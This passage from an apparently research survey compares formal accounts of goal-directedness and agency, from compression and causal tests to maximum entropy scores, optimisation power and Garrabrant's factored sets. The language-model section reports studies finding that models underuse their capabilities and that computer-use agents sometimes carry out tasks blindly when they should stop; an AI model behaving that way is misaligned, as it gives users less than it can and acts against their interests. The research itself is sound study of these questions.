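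*Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions two ways to exclude trivial goals: penalising complicated utility functions, and considering only goals that are not about the system's own actions. In the grid, the second rule allows preferences between squares but not between turns, which removes the goal of running in circles. On any circular route, some pair of neighbouring squares is on average as good as the whole circle, so a triangle that cares only about where it is would do just as well in the long run by going back and forth between them. But the rule requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an action and what as an outcome.

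McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, allow the observer to invent the system's beliefs as well as its goals. The observer posits an environment that the system believes it is in and a signal that marks success. A behaviour is optimal if no other would give a higher chance of at least one success in that environment. They prove that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some choice of environment and signal if and only if it is deterministic.

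In one direction, the proof relies on interpreting the system as believing that any departure from its actual behaviour would immediately and permanently end its chance of success. On this interpretation, the circling triangle keeps turning because it believes that a single wrong move would make it fail. The other direction uses the fact that a system that acts at random is a mixture of several deterministic systems. If the mixture is optimal, each of those systems is optimal too, so the optimum isn't unique. Random behaviour still has a trivial interpretation, as pursuit of a goal that every action serves equally well.

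McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The result holds even for an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, so observing more pipes can't answer the challenge. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) add that Orseau and colleagues assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start, and they question whether behaviour can separate the two even in principle.

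The theorem rules out any test based only on whether a behaviour is optimal for something. It doesn't rule out a test that also measures how long a description the goal and beliefs need. For the believer who fears any departure, describing the belief takes as long as describing its entire behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank such interpretations by quality, and that this one would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent. They suspect that a ranking might come from bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power.

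The causal account excludes trivial goals in another way. If a system's only goal is to make certain movements, changing what those movements lead to gives it no reason to change its policy, however complicated the goal is. The rock stays put and the triangle keeps circling, so the experimenter finds no decision. But a real agent that cared only about its own movements, such as a dancer who performs steps for their own sake, would also go undetected unless the experimenter could change something the dancer valued about the dance.

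### When a device can contain an agent

Orseau and colleagues consider a list of every device that a computer program can describe, which would avoid leaving out the right one. Each device has a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the length of its program in bits, so a device that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024. If any program describes the system correctly, the weighted mixture of all the devices soon predicts almost as well as that program does.

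This solution is so general that it may undermine the distinction it is meant to support. One of the programs is an interpreter for agents, which takes a goal, works out the best actions and outputs them. Adding a goal to the interpreter produces a device description of the agent. The device description is therefore at most the length of the interpreter longer than the agent description, however long the behaviour continues.

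If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the odds for an agent can't exceed 2^100 to 1. The highest odds in the gridworld correspond to only 49 bits, but many other agents would reach the limit. Once a system's behaviour is too complicated for a direct description, its shortest device description will be the interpreter plus its goal. A mouse and a chess champion would then get almost the same odds, and those odds would depend on the length of the interpreter in the observer's programming language.

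Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. A device that has to plan its moves then gets less weight than one that only reacts. But the time the observer spends working out an agent's best moves doesn't count against the agent description, so with this correction almost everything might look like an agent. They propose to compensate by counting each bit of the goal twice, so that a goal of 10 bits counts as 20. This also penalises trivial goals heavily, because such a goal contains the whole behaviour. However, they offer the doubling only as an example and give no argument for a factor of two. A different factor could change whether a borderline system is classed as an agent.

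### Compressing the world instead of the behaviour

A similar-sounding proposal concerns what an agent does to the world. In the LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), John Wentworth defines optimising as changing the world so that a particular code can describe it in fewer bits. He uses Flint's builders as an example. A code designed for a world that probably contains a house assigns a short string to a finished house and a long one to a pile of timber. When the builders turn the timber into a house, they shorten the world's description under that code.

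He shows that any utility function on a finite set of states has a matching code, which assigns each state a probability proportional to 2^*u*, where *u* is its utility. If the timber has a utility of 0, a half-built house 1 and a finished house 3, their probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 8, and their strings have ideal lengths of about 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits. Each additional unit of utility shortens the string by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same task as minimising expected length. The expected length is the sum of two terms, one measuring how unpredictable the outcome is and the other how far its probabilities are from those built into the code. In that sense, an agent that maximises utility makes the world resemble the model defined by the code's probabilities.

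This equivalence doesn't support Orseau and colleagues' test, because the test compresses behaviour while the equivalence is about compressing outcomes. The builders' movements might take volumes to record, although the result is easy to describe as a house. The circling triangle's behaviour is easy to describe, but it achieves nothing. Wentworth also allows for systems in which no separate part does the optimising. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley therefore counts as optimising, since a code can assign the shortest string to the lowest point.

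The number of bits saved also doesn't measure how strongly a system is optimising. Multiplying all the utilities by ten leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but each original unit of utility now saves ten bits instead of one. The description of the optimised world can still be long. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe, and a person who dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of its possible states and likes all the others equally. Even if she always gets a state she likes, describing which one still takes 99.58 bits.

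## Can prediction and causal models be combined in one measure?

With the compression account, we can't tell from a single choice between left and right whether a mouse wants cheese, and with the causal account we can tell only if somebody changes the mouse's environment. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and three co-authors try to combine the two approaches. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices, using a causal model to work out which choices the goal favours.

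### A score for the mouse

The modeller first chooses a decision, such as the mouse's direction, and a utility, such as 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. She then predicts what a mouse with that utility would do. Even a hungry mouse makes mistakes, so predicting that it always makes the best choice would be too strict. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of average utility the mouse could achieve, from worst to best. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except its average utility.

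For a single decision, these policies give each action a probability proportional to e^(*βu*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and *β* stands for the mouse's rationality. If *β* is 0, the mouse chooses at random. The larger *β* is, the more reliably it takes the best action, and a negative *β* makes it favour the worst. The modeller picks the *β* that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour and compares the result with random choice:

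score = average of log₂(probability of the choice under the best *β* / probability under random choice).

On the usual ice, going right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. If the mouse always goes right, a very large *β* predicts this with near certainty, and the score is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If it goes right 80 per cent of the time, the best *β* is about 3.5 and the score is

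0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. The paper's example has no ice, and its mouse can tell where the cheese is, but the scores are the same (0.69 and 0.19 in natural logarithms).

A mouse that always goes the wrong way also scores 1 bit, because a large negative *β* predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is no more accidental than consistent success. They mention that one could instead give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice.

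The score doesn't depend on how much the choice matters, as long as it matters at all. On ice where *p* is 0.51, going right improves the mouse's chances by only 1.6 percentage points, but always going right still scores 1 bit. At 0.5 the score drops to 0, since nothing the mouse does affects its chances. The maximum score depends on the number of moves and the options at each. It is 1 bit for one choice between two directions, but 20 bits for ten moves with four options each, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable.

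### Computing it, and guessing the goal

The algorithm for finding the best *β* starts with a guess and compares the average utility that guess predicts with the average the system achieves. Suppose cheese is worth 1, no cheese is worth −1, there is no ice, and the mouse reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its average utility is 0.6. If the first guess is 0, the predicted average is 0, and the algorithm raises *β* until the prediction reaches 0.6, at about 0.69. If there are several decisions in a row, the algorithm works backwards from the last one, because the value of a move depends on what the system will probably do next.

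If the goal is unknown, the modeller supplies a set of candidate utility functions and takes the highest score among them. For example, if she allows every utility that depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three candidates: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and not caring. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility, and the algorithm adjusts the network and *β* together. This search may miss the best utility, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

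MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent upwards. The agent gets 10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for any other square. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time. The scores below use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.

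| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the actual reward therefore falls as the goal grows, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for an unknown goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the actual reward. In the first row, the search with an unknown goal found a lower score than that of the actual reward, which suggests that the search missed the best utility.

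In the other experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. When it did so 10 per cent of the time, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 with the goal unknown. At 50 per cent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The 2.4 is surprisingly low compared with an optimal agent's 37.8, probably because the exponential formula predicts fewer mistakes that lose a lot of reward than mistakes that lose little, whereas this agent's random actions were as likely to take it over the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues treat all mistakes as equally likely, so their model would have suited this agent better.

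### Habits and accidents

Unlike Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues do not lower the score for the information needed to specify the goal, which is why a single choice between two directions can score a full bit. Short records can therefore give scores that are too high. When the modeller has only a record of choices, MacDermott and colleagues recommend averaging over the record and call the result an unbiased estimate. But a mouse that picks its direction by tossing a coin has a true score of 0, and after one toss the estimate is 1 bit whichever way the mouse goes, because a large positive *β* fits one direction perfectly and a large negative *β* fits the other. After two tosses the estimate averages half a bit. The average error shrinks as the record grows, to less than a hundredth of a bit after 100 tosses.

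The measure also leaves out the comparison with devices, so it compares the goal only with random choice. The rock in the pipe scores 1 bit if a modeller treats staying and moving as its two options and stopping the water as its utility.

The causal model doesn't remove this problem. The modeller uses it to work out what would have happened if the mouse had gone left, but doesn't have to find out what the mouse would have done if the ice had been different. Because the measure doesn't consider how a system would behave under changed mechanisms, systems that are optimal by accident still score highly. The two commuters get equal scores as long as their umbrellas are sound, although only one of them would leave a leaky umbrella at home.

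MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score holds only for the conditions in which they measured it. They suggest that measuring it after interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. The mouse example illustrates how this might work. A mouse that adapts makes the best choice in all four combinations of ice and cheese, and scores 1 bit per choice. A mouse that always goes right is correct in two combinations and wrong in the other two. If the modeller must use one *β* for all four, the best fit is *β* = 0, and this mouse scores 0. If she fits a new *β* for each combination, however, it scores 1 bit every time, because she can explain its failures as deliberate.

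*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) builds a profile of agency from interventions. An investigator marks off a subsystem, randomises variables in either the subsystem or its surroundings, and records how the other responds. But these interventions change the values of variables, as opening a window changes the temperature of a room, and a thermostat with a fixed rule also responds to such changes.

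MacDermott and colleagues also claim an advantage over the causal account. In their example, the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable that changes from trial to trial. If the position is redrawn as a mechanism, the procedure of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent where it found none before, while the new score stays the same. This avoids Carey's objection about sorting variables into mechanisms and object-level variables, but the modeller still has to choose which variables count as decisions and which as possible targets. If she overlooks a system's actual target, the system may get a low score however hard it pursues that target.

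### Cheese that isn't there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the measure on cases where the mouse's policy makes no difference. In one, the mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Every policy does equally well, so the measure can't distinguish searching from wandering. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. That seems backwards, since every policy scores 0 in these cases. The measure is too strict for the empty grid, because even a mouse that searches every corner scores 0, as would the prospector in the hill without gold.

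Their point about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the same moves in the grid serve all three goals, the goals get the same score, and the modeller has to change the grid to separate them. Another difficulty arises when two mice choose at the same time and respond to each other's strategies, because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

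Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more, describing their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Once the variables and conditions are fixed, though, the score doesn't depend on who calculates it.

### Improbable outcomes

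A much older measure depends only on the result, not on the choices. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed counting the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one by the system's own preferences, and dividing by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of this fraction. If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the power is 10 bits.

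For the mouse there are two outcomes. Getting the cheese takes 1 bit of optimisation power, and missing it takes 0, because both outcomes are at least as good as missing it. The averages on the usual ice differ considerably from the scores for goal-directedness:

| Mouse | Goal-directedness (bits) | Average optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 1 | 0.70 |
| Goes right 80 per cent of the time | 0.28 | 0.62 |
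| Chooses at random | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always goes left | 1 | 0.30 |

Luck raises the random mouse's optimisation power, and slipping lowers the first mouse's. Yudkowsky also suggested rating a plan by how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high, which removes the effect of luck. Going right then always scores 1 bit and going left scores 0.

He counted something as pursuing a goal only if the outcome was improbable and the goal described what happens better than any account without goals. The second condition, similar to one Orseau and colleagues later used, rules out a coin that always lands heads.

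One commenter doubted that the number of bits measures the evidence for an optimiser. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The measure also depends on what one assumes would happen without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows this to be whatever would happen if the system did nothing. A mouse that stayed in the middle square would never find the cheese, so by that standard finding it takes infinite optimisation power.

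### Language models that don't do their best

A system that tries hard and fails can look like one that isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, mix up the two. They hold the system's capabilities fixed and define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its capabilities − random result).

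Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.2, and they would average 16.8 if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random towers divided by its possible gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 by making full use of its abilities, and a model that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

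To estimate the abilities, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested them separately. For the tower, they first asked the model only to find the height of one block, using measurements that were off by about 10 per cent. Then they simulated a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025.

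Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In a task to build two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the ranking was similar across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

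The method assumes that short tasks require less motivation than long ones. If a model is careless even when measuring a single block, the method counts that carelessness as a lack of ability. The scores also cover only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give brief answers may have taken fewer measurements because it was pursuing brevity.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) separates intention from success in another way. It studies AI agents that operate a computer and may blindly carry out a task when they should stop. A second language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions and judges separately whether the agent intended to go ahead and whether it succeeded. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, with a language model as the observer.

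Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, hold the goal fixed and allow for mistaken beliefs. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids it could see in full. It chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. They also trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

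This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map of the grid. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches would occur by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. When Arghal and colleagues altered activity in single layers of the network, the model's choices did not change, so they have not shown that the model uses the decoded map.

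The researchers also rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. In other grids they placed a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, perhaps because keys are usually useful in games. These experiments changed the layout of the grids but not the effect of each move. To apply the causal account's test, someone would have to make "up" move the model down, tell the model about the change, and see whether it still reached the goal.

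## In what sense does the future influence an agent's present?

When an agent acts for the sake of an outcome, something later seems to explain something earlier. A mouse, for example, turns right because it will find cheese there. Similarly, if somebody made "up" move a language model down, and the model changed its moves to suit, its choices would depend on where each move was about to take it. Garrabrant's *Saving Time* bases its definition of agency on this idea, describing an agent as a mechanism through which the future can affect the past.

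### The model, the choice and the consequence

Garrabrant separates the consequences of an action from an abstract model of those consequences. The model comes first, then the choice, then the consequences, so he isn't proposing that anything physically travels back in time. The mouse's model might be no more than an expectation that turning right usually leads to cheese. It leaves out details of the actual outcome, such as where exactly the mouse will slide to a halt and how large the piece of cheese is.

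The model can also be wrong. A share-trading program buys when its model predicts that the price will rise, even if the price is about to fall. If consequences could influence choices, nobody would lose money on shares. The future appears to influence the present only when the model is accurate, and it is usually accurate because the model and the outcome have a common cause. For example, the experimenter's habit of putting cheese on the right shaped the mouse's expectation in earlier rounds, and it will also determine where the mouse finds the cheese this time.

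Kenton and colleagues trace the idea of the future influencing the past to Garrabrant and to a 1951 volume of cybernetics proceedings. Mead, Teuber and von Foerster edited the volume and also wrote *A Note by the Editors* (1951). The volume came from a series of ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 on circular causation and feedback in biological and social systems. A diagram of a thermostat, its heater and the room contains a loop if it doesn't show when each event happens, and one could read the loop as the room's future temperature controlling the heater now.

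Feedback looks circular only until its events are dated. The temperature at nine o'clock controls the heater at nine o'clock, which affects the temperature a minute later. Feedback therefore involves no influence from the future, and a thermostat doesn't even behave as if the future influenced it. If a room is at 15 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 turns the heater on, whether the windows are closed and the room will reach 20 degrees, or one is wide open on a cold day and it may never do so. A person who knew about the open window might close it first, or leave the heater off to save fuel. Her action would depend on what it was going to achieve, but she would need only her present knowledge of the window to choose it.

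### Arrows from the outcome to the policy

Kenton and colleagues say their definition "matches closely" Garrabrant's, and point to the arrows in their diagram of the mouse. The arrows between object-level variables follow the physical order, from the mouse's choice to its position to the cheese, but the arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the rules for the position and the cheese to the mouse's policy.

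These arrows don't start in the future either. The rule for placing the cheese holds in every round, including those the mouse has already played, so it isn't an event that happens after the mouse has turned. As with the bandit algorithm, an arrow seems to run from a reward to the choice that led to it only because the modeller has merged separate rounds. Between those rounds, every arrow runs forward in time. *Saving Time* treats loops in systems that persist over time similarly, as a useful simplification of a larger diagram that includes time.

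An experiment with a single round would confirm this. Suppose the mouse has learned to go right, and the experimenter then gives the cheese a 70 per cent chance of being on the left for one round, without warning. If the outcome of that round could influence the choice, the mouse would go left. Since it can't, the mouse goes right and has a 30 per cent chance of finding the cheese. The experimenter could tell a human subject about the change, but this would affect the choice only if she did so beforehand.

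Both accounts therefore look for choices that depend on what such choices lead to. Garrabrant attributes this dependence to a model, whereas Kenton and colleagues test for it from the outside and don't ask what produces it. The accounts differ further when an agent has no earlier rounds to learn from, or when other people respond to its policy.

### Newcomb's problem

One of Garrabrant's main examples is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one. She can take both or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

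Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000.

Garrabrant thinks Newcomb's problem is confusing because we want to say that the agent's decision comes before the predictor fills the boxes, although a simulation of every atom would show the boxes being filled first. The agent is made of those atoms, yet she shouldn't decide as though she couldn't change anything. Garrabrant suggests that events may have a "logical" order as well as a physical one, and that in the logical order an abstract model of her action comes before the filling of the boxes.

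In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan asked what detail the abstract model could be missing if the predictor is always right. Garrabrant replied that one can then treat what the agent does as a single variable that influences both the boxes and her choice. This conflicts with physical time but doesn't create a loop. A loop could arise only if she can also work out what the predictor has predicted, because she could then do the opposite. Garrabrant avoids this by arguing that she can't reproduce all of her own reasoning inside that reasoning, since the copy would have to fit inside the original. She can only work out some abstract facts about what she will do, and these come before the full process of deciding.

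Kenton and colleagues don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but their diagrams could represent it with an arrow from the person's policy to the rule for filling the closed box. But their theorem assumes that agents play best responses, which take everything else as given. If the rule for filling the box is fixed, the best response is to take both boxes. Somebody who takes only the closed box because her policy influences its contents therefore violates the assumption. Their procedure should still find her decision, because her choice also affects her payoff directly. If the experimenter fixed the contents of the closed box and replaced the $1,000 in the transparent box with an invoice for $1,000, she would leave the transparent box behind.

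### A payoff through somebody else's response

The procedure fails if the choice has no such direct effect. Kenton and colleagues give an abstract case with two agents, which a farm can illustrate. Every year a landowner plants clover in either her east field or her west field. A beekeeper has to place his hives before he can see where the clover is, and he gets more honey if he picks the field with the clover. The landowner has no use for clover, but her orchard is next to the east field and bears more fruit if the hives are there. She therefore always plants the clover in the east, and the beekeeper puts his hives there because he knows this.

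In any one year, the landowner's planting makes no difference to the orchard, because the hives are already in place. Her policy matters only because the beekeeper responds to it. To test whether she plants for the sake of the fruit, the experimenter might make the orchard benefit from hives in the west, while holding every other rule fixed, including the beekeeper's. But if he will put the hives in the east whatever she does, she has no reason to plant differently. The procedure finds no arrow from the fruit's mechanism to her policy, and it labels both her planting and the fruit as chance variables.

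Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised diagram is still accurate in such cases, because it contains a path from the first agent's policy, through the second agent's policy, to the first agent's utility. Their assumptions exclude agents who exploit this path, and they leave the question of which agents learn to do so for future work.

On Garrabrant's account, the landowner is an agent because she foresees what her planting will lead to and chooses accordingly. She also fits the informal version of the causal account, since she would plant in the west if beekeepers started to avoid clover. So the fault is in the algorithm, not in the idea behind it. The fault is serious because this kind of influence is common. For example, a shopkeeper who gives refunds for the sake of his reputation also relies on how people respond to his policy.

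### Programs that read each other's code

Garrabrant's clearest example of a loop involves two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each program is a FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

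Two FairBots cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever or giving up and defecting, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can establish this from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Given enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate.

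Garrabrant wants to say that each program's cooperation in some sense causes the other's. He considers giving each program its own order of events, but thinks this would lose the loop, which is an important part of the structure. His solution is again abstraction. The abstract proof that the programs cooperate comes before their step-by-step runs.

Kenton and colleagues don't need to remove the loop, because they allow loops among mechanisms. But they assume that the equations in a loop have exactly one solution. The condition that each program cooperates exactly when the other does has two solutions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. So the proof, not the loop alone, determines what FairBots do, which supports Garrabrant's view that the proof is the better place to start.

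The accounts also disagree about whether a FairBot is an agent. Garrabrant calls it one, but by the causal account's test the finished program is not an agent, because its rule is as fixed as a thermostat's. Two FairBots would keep cooperating even if somebody changed the payoffs so that cooperation hurt them both.

### Variables that are versions of other variables

Garrabrant's solution requires diagrams that contain both a detailed variable and an abstract version of it. He argues that the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on which Kenton and colleagues build, handle such pairs badly. For example, the mouse's exact final position in centimetres determines which side it ends up on, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed variable to the abstract one. In all of Garrabrant's examples, however, the abstract version comes first.

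A modeller could reverse the arrow. But she could then add a second copy of the side, placed after the exact position and determined by it. The two copies would always agree, so she could swap them without changing anything observable. Garrabrant also told Filan that inferring causes from data is much harder when some variables determine others.

Kenton and colleagues avoid these difficulties by advising modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. The mouse's side and exact position break this rule, because a mouse 10 centimetres to the right of the centre can't be on the left. Their procedure depends on the rule because the experimenter finds out what a variable influences by varying it while holding everything else fixed, and she can't move the mouse to the other side without changing its exact position.

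The causal account can still represent what an agent expects. Expectations can be wrong, so the mouse's expectation and the actual outcome are logically independent. Filan made a similar point in the interview, and Garrabrant agreed, but he said that his real disagreement with Pearl might lie elsewhere. He thinks a variable is nothing more than the information it carries, so if two thermometers always agree, he would see no sense in asking which one a thermostat responds to. An experimenter could find out by breaking one of them. Garrabrant could accept her answer if breakages are among the possibilities, because the thermometers then don't always agree.

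### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* defines time without arrows, starting from a finite set of possible worlds. A question such as "Which side is the mouse on?" sorts these worlds into groups, one for each answer. A factorisation is a set of questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers to them fits exactly one world. A question's history is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. One question comes before another if the second's history contains all of the first's and at least one more factor. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factors.

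The simplest interesting case has two bits and therefore four worlds: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The two factors are the values of the first and second bits. The first bit depends on only one factor, while whether the bits differ (their exclusive-or) depends on both. The first bit therefore comes before the exclusive-or.

However, the first bit and the exclusive-or of the two bits could also serve as the factors, because together they identify every world. The second bit would then depend on both factors and come after the first bit. A set of four worlds has four factorisations, and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant calls Pearl's method "cheating" because whoever supplies the list of variables has already done much of the work of choosing a factorisation.

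Data can help to choose between factorisations. Suppose somebody sends bits down a noisy line. She sends a 1 30 per cent of the time, and the line flips 20 per cent of all bits, whatever their value. An investigator has a column of sent bits and a column of received bits, but doesn't know which is which. The columns are correlated, but an investigator using Pearl's method can't tell from that alone whether one causes the other or a third variable causes both. Garrabrant would also check whether either column is independent of the mismatches. The mismatch rate is 20 per cent for both sent 1s and sent 0s, but about 37 per cent for received 1s and 10 per cent for received 0s. Only the sent bits are independent of the mismatches, so they come first.

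The proof is short. Call the sent bit *X*, the received bit *Y* and the mismatch *V*.

1. *X* and *V* are orthogonal, so they have no factors in common.
2. *Y* and *V* together settle *X*, so each of *X*'s factors belongs to *Y* or *V*. None belongs to *V*, so all of them belong to *Y*.
3. *X* and *Y* together settle *V*, so by the same reasoning all of *V*'s factors belong to *Y*. *V* has at least one, because it varies.
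4. *Y* therefore has all of *X*'s factors and at least one more.

The first step is the weak point because two questions can be independent in the data by coincidence without being orthogonal. If the sender used 0s and 1s equally often, the received bits would also be independent of the mismatches, and no factorisation would fit the data. The method therefore needs an assumption much like faithfulness, which control systems often violate.

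Under this definition, an abstract question never comes after a more detailed version of itself, because whatever settles the detailed question also settles the abstract one. This is the order that *Saving Time* called for. Garrabrant applies the definition to the Game of Life, with the cells of the starting position as the factors. Among single cells, one comes before another only if it belongs to an earlier step and is close enough to affect it, so the order agrees with the game's time steps.

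Comparing a single cell with a whole block can give a different result. On a board of 21 by 21 cells, the state of the central cell at step 7 depends on the 225 starting cells within seven squares of it. The state of the central 11 by 11 block at step 5 depends on all 441 starting cells. The single cell at step 7 therefore counts as earlier than the block at step 5. "Earlier" here only means that fewer facts about the start are enough to determine the state, not that anything has moved backwards through the game.

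This makes precise Garrabrant's idea that an outline of a later event can precede a detailed account of an earlier one, but it doesn't yet define an agent. Garrabrant lists unravelling causal loops among the applications still to be worked out. He and others have since developed the approach under the name of factored space models.

### Acting because it works

Biologists and philosophers faced the same suspicion of backward causation long before Garrabrant. The biologist Ernst Mayr, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, listed backward causation among four reasons why talk of purposes in biology remains controversial. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, remarked that people equate teleology with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization".

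In a 1973 article and a 1976 book, Larry Wright proposed a way to explain behaviour by its consequences without this belief. In his analysis, behaviour is directed at a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs *because* it tends to do so. The mouse goes right for the sake of the cheese because going right tends to lead to cheese. This tendency already existed in earlier rounds, when the mouse was rewarded for going right. The explanation still holds if the mouse slips this time and finds nothing. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate about what it means for something to have a function, and describes much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea, including work by people who deny that they are refining it.

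The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a well-known counterexample. A scientist notices a leak in a gas hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak tends to keep him unconscious, and it continues because it has that effect. It therefore meets both of Wright's conditions, but nobody would say that the hose leaks in order to keep the scientist unconscious.

The causal account seems to handle this case better. A gas mask would end the leak, because the scientist could then repair the hose, so the leak responds to a change in its effects. But the second condition for a terminal edge requires this response to disappear once the leak has no effect on him. The response remains, because even with the mask on, he would leave the hose unrepaired if he had taken a sleeping pill.

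A second counterexample, from genetics, challenges theories that explain a trait's function by its history of natural selection. Buller, who credits it to Godfrey-Smith, describes a gene called the segregation distorter, which disables sperm that carry the other version of the gene. A male with one copy of each version would normally pass them on equally often, but the distorter is present in 95 to 99 per cent of his working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can reproduce. Disabling sperm explains why the gene survives, yet biologists don't call that its function. The causal account's second condition may not exclude this case, because selection would stop favouring the disabling of sperm if it no longer affected which genes a male passed on.

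Neither of Wright's conditions requires a model. A mouse that only repeats whichever turn was rewarded in the past can meet both. It would be an agent by Garrabrant's definition only if it also represented where the turn leads.

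## Must a system that passes these tests contain a model of the world?

Of the accounts compared so far, only Garrabrant's requires an agent to have a model of what its actions lead to. This difference would matter less if someone proved that any system that passes the other tests has a model anyway. Several theorems are roughly of this kind, but their definitions of "model" differ. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

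### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy.

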